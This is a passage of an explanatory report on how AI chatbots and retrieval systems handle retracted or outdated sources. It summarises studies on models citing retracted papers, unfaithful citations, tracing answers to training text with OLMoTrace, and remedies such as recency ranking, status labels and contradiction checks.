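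In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao and colleagues (2025) wrote a question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. DeepSeek's low count may overstate its ability to notice retractions, because a model that can't find a paper won't use it either.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools marketed specifically for research didn't answer all five correctly for any paper. One of them, SciSpace, included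 the retracted paper in its overview without a warning for eight of the 15 papers. Developers have since replaced many of these versions, so the scores describe the tools as they were in mid-2025.

Models without web access depend on what they learned in training. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three such models about 161 prominent retracted papers, and each failed to identify more than 80% of them as retracted. The models often answered that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which was true but irrelevant. When asked about sound papers, they wrongly reported a retraction in about one in 900 answers.

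Training data is one likely reason models miss retractions. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. An AI model did almost all the reading for this study, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops related tools. However, the estimate comes from matching titles and years against a public list, and others can repeat that matching.

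Looking up whether a paper has been retracted works much better than relying on a model's memory. The free research index OpenAlex had flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in another of Gracia's samples, so a chatbot that checked every paper against such an index before using it would have caught nearly all of them. The check would not cover hospital guidelines or building registers, because nobody keeps a public list of the withdrawn ones.

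### A citation may not show where an answer came from

Many chatbots cite documents in their answers, and readers treat these citations as a record of provenance. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes whether a cited document supports a statement (correctness) from whether the document helped cause the model to make that statement (faithfulness).

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" from its training, and cites a document that agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful, because the answer didn't come from that document. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is true, but it gives an auditor the wrong source.

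Reading the cited document can show whether a citation is correct, but testing whether it is faithful, meaning that the document influenced the answer, requires an experiment, such as asking the question again after removing or changing the document. For example, when one of Ahmed and colleagues' outdated documents overturned an answer, the document had clearly influenced it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model may have drawn the same fact from another passage or learned it during training.

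Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They compared an ordinary model with three search agents trained from it using rewards for correct answers. The agents were no better, and one was slightly worse. This makes sense because the reward did not depend on whether the citations were faithful.

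If a hospital withdraws its guideline on blood thinners and searches its logs for answers that cited it, the search will miss any answer that depended on the guideline but cited a textbook. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend logging every passage the model read. Searching that log is safer because it includes documents the model used without citing. However, the search will also return more answers that didn't depend on the guideline, and the log can't show what the model took from its training.

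### What OLMoTrace matches

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for tracing a model's answers to its training text. It requires access to the training text and the ability to index it, so outside auditors can't use it on most commercial models.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a tool that looks for maximal spans, the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear verbatim in the training text. It then retrieves the documents containing these spans and ranks them with BM25, a standard formula that gives weight to shared words, especially rare ones.

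The search is fast because the index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Each comparison halves the list left to search, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes only about 40 comparisons (2^40 is roughly 1.1 trillion).

Exact matching fails when the wording changes. The paper on code snippets tested this by renaming variables in programs. OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets, but for snippets longer than 15 tokens (words or parts of words), it ranked the true source much lower than another method did. Each new name broke the match, leaving only short fragments that appeared in many programs.

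A match also doesn't prove that a document influenced the model. A sentence like "clopidogrel makes bleeding more likely" may appear on thousands of training pages, and removing any one of them would probably not change the model's output. The model could also have learned the fact from pages that worded it differently.

Researchers estimate how much each training example affected a model because measuring this directly would require retraining the model without that example, which takes too much computation to do for every answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) made such estimates for a model with eight billion parameters. The keyword-search method BM25 was better than these estimates at finding texts that stated a given fact, but some texts that influenced the model's answer did not state the fact.

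A source can share words with an answer without having influenced the model, and this can distort tests of tracing methods. *DATE-LM* (2025) points out that in earlier tests the "correct" source usually shared words with the answer, so keyword search scored well whether or not it had found what influenced the model. OLMoTrace is useful for spotting copied text and finding pages where a claim appears, but an auditor should treat those pages as leads to investigate.

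### Filters, labels and second checks

Developers have tried three main remedies: keeping old documents away from the model, labelling what it reads, and checking documents for contradictions. The figures below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the remedies directly.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rank newer documents higher (Ouyang and colleagues) | Searches with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50% | Searches with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70% |
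| Show dates only (Ahmed and colleagues) | Two large models switched from the old to the new answer in 6 and 7 of 50 cases | A date doesn't show whether a rule has ended |
| State when the old rule ended (Ahmed and colleagues) | The same models switched in 47 to 50 of 50 cases | Somebody has to know when it ended |
| Label the original and the correction, with dates (Gracia) | Five models' choice of the corrected version rose from 53% to 93% | The model needs both versions |
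| Check new documents for contradictions (Zahweh and colleagues) | Affected questions with a wrong passage in the top five fell from 85% to 18% | The check missed a third of real contradictions |

Filtering by age takes little computation, but it can remove old documents that are still correct. *FRESCO* (2026) describes a method that adds a time score, which shrinks as a document gets older, to the document's similarity score. Suppose the city asks where the gas main runs near building B. A 12-year-old survey has a similarity of 0.80, and a one-year-old news item about gas prices has 0.70. If the time score is 0.3 divided by the age in years, the survey gets 0.80 + 0.025 = 0.825 and the news item gets 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00. The method ranks the news item above the survey, even though the survey still shows where the pipe is.

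Language models that rerank passages may do something similar without being instructed to. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added artificial dates to passages without changing their content, and all seven models tested ranked passages with newer dates higher. The dates reversed more than a quarter of Llama 3 8B's choices between two passages.

Filters also depend on accurate dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker that combined relevance with recency, and it lowered by 4.6 to 10 percentage points the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned. The reranker helped little when documents had no dates, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top of the ranking. The copying date on building B's entry would have that effect.

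The strictest filter keeps only the latest version of everything. *NuggetIndex* (2026) tested this filter and found almost no contradictory answers, but the search also retrieved none of the facts needed. The paper proposes storing each fact with the period in which it is valid, so that an old fact stays available for as long as it is true, but somebody still has to notice when it stops being true.

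Labels work best when they state a document's status. Gracia showed models the original and corrected versions of passages of EU law. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version about half the time, as if guessing. With labels identifying the original and the official correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases and the smallest in 65%. Ahmed and colleagues' date-only test was harder because the model saw only one old document and today's date, from which even a careful person couldn't tell whether a newer rule existed.

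A general instruction is a weak substitute for a label. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritise the revised evidence, the share of answers with outdated content fell only from 5.9% to 4.3%. Grades like those in the Admiralty code might help with unreliable sources, but Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that a few copies of a low-graded report could outweigh its grade.

In a contradiction check, a language model compares passages and reports those that disagree. Zahweh and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to run this check when a new document arrived, then asked a person to resolve each conflict. Their test used a simulated person who always chose correctly, which real staff would not. Accuracy on the affected questions rose from 61.0% to 63.5%, but the gain was too small to rule out chance. Accuracy was 66.5% when the collection had no wrong documents. *ConflictRAG* (2026)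 reports gains of 5 to 6 percentage points from checking passages after retrieval, or 3 to 4 after allowing for the AI judge's possible preference for neatly formatted answers.

The check by Zahweh and colleagues often missed passages that were identical except for one name or number, because the model detected the difference but classified it as unimportant. This is a serious weakness because a revised dose often appears as a single changed number in otherwise identical text. Checking every pair of documents also takes a lot of computation. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) notes that 20 documents make 190 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of documents.

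A contradiction also doesn't show which document is right, and an outdated collection may contain no contradictions. The city's two registers and its occupancy estimate all treat building B as a warehouse, so comparing them would be another circular check.
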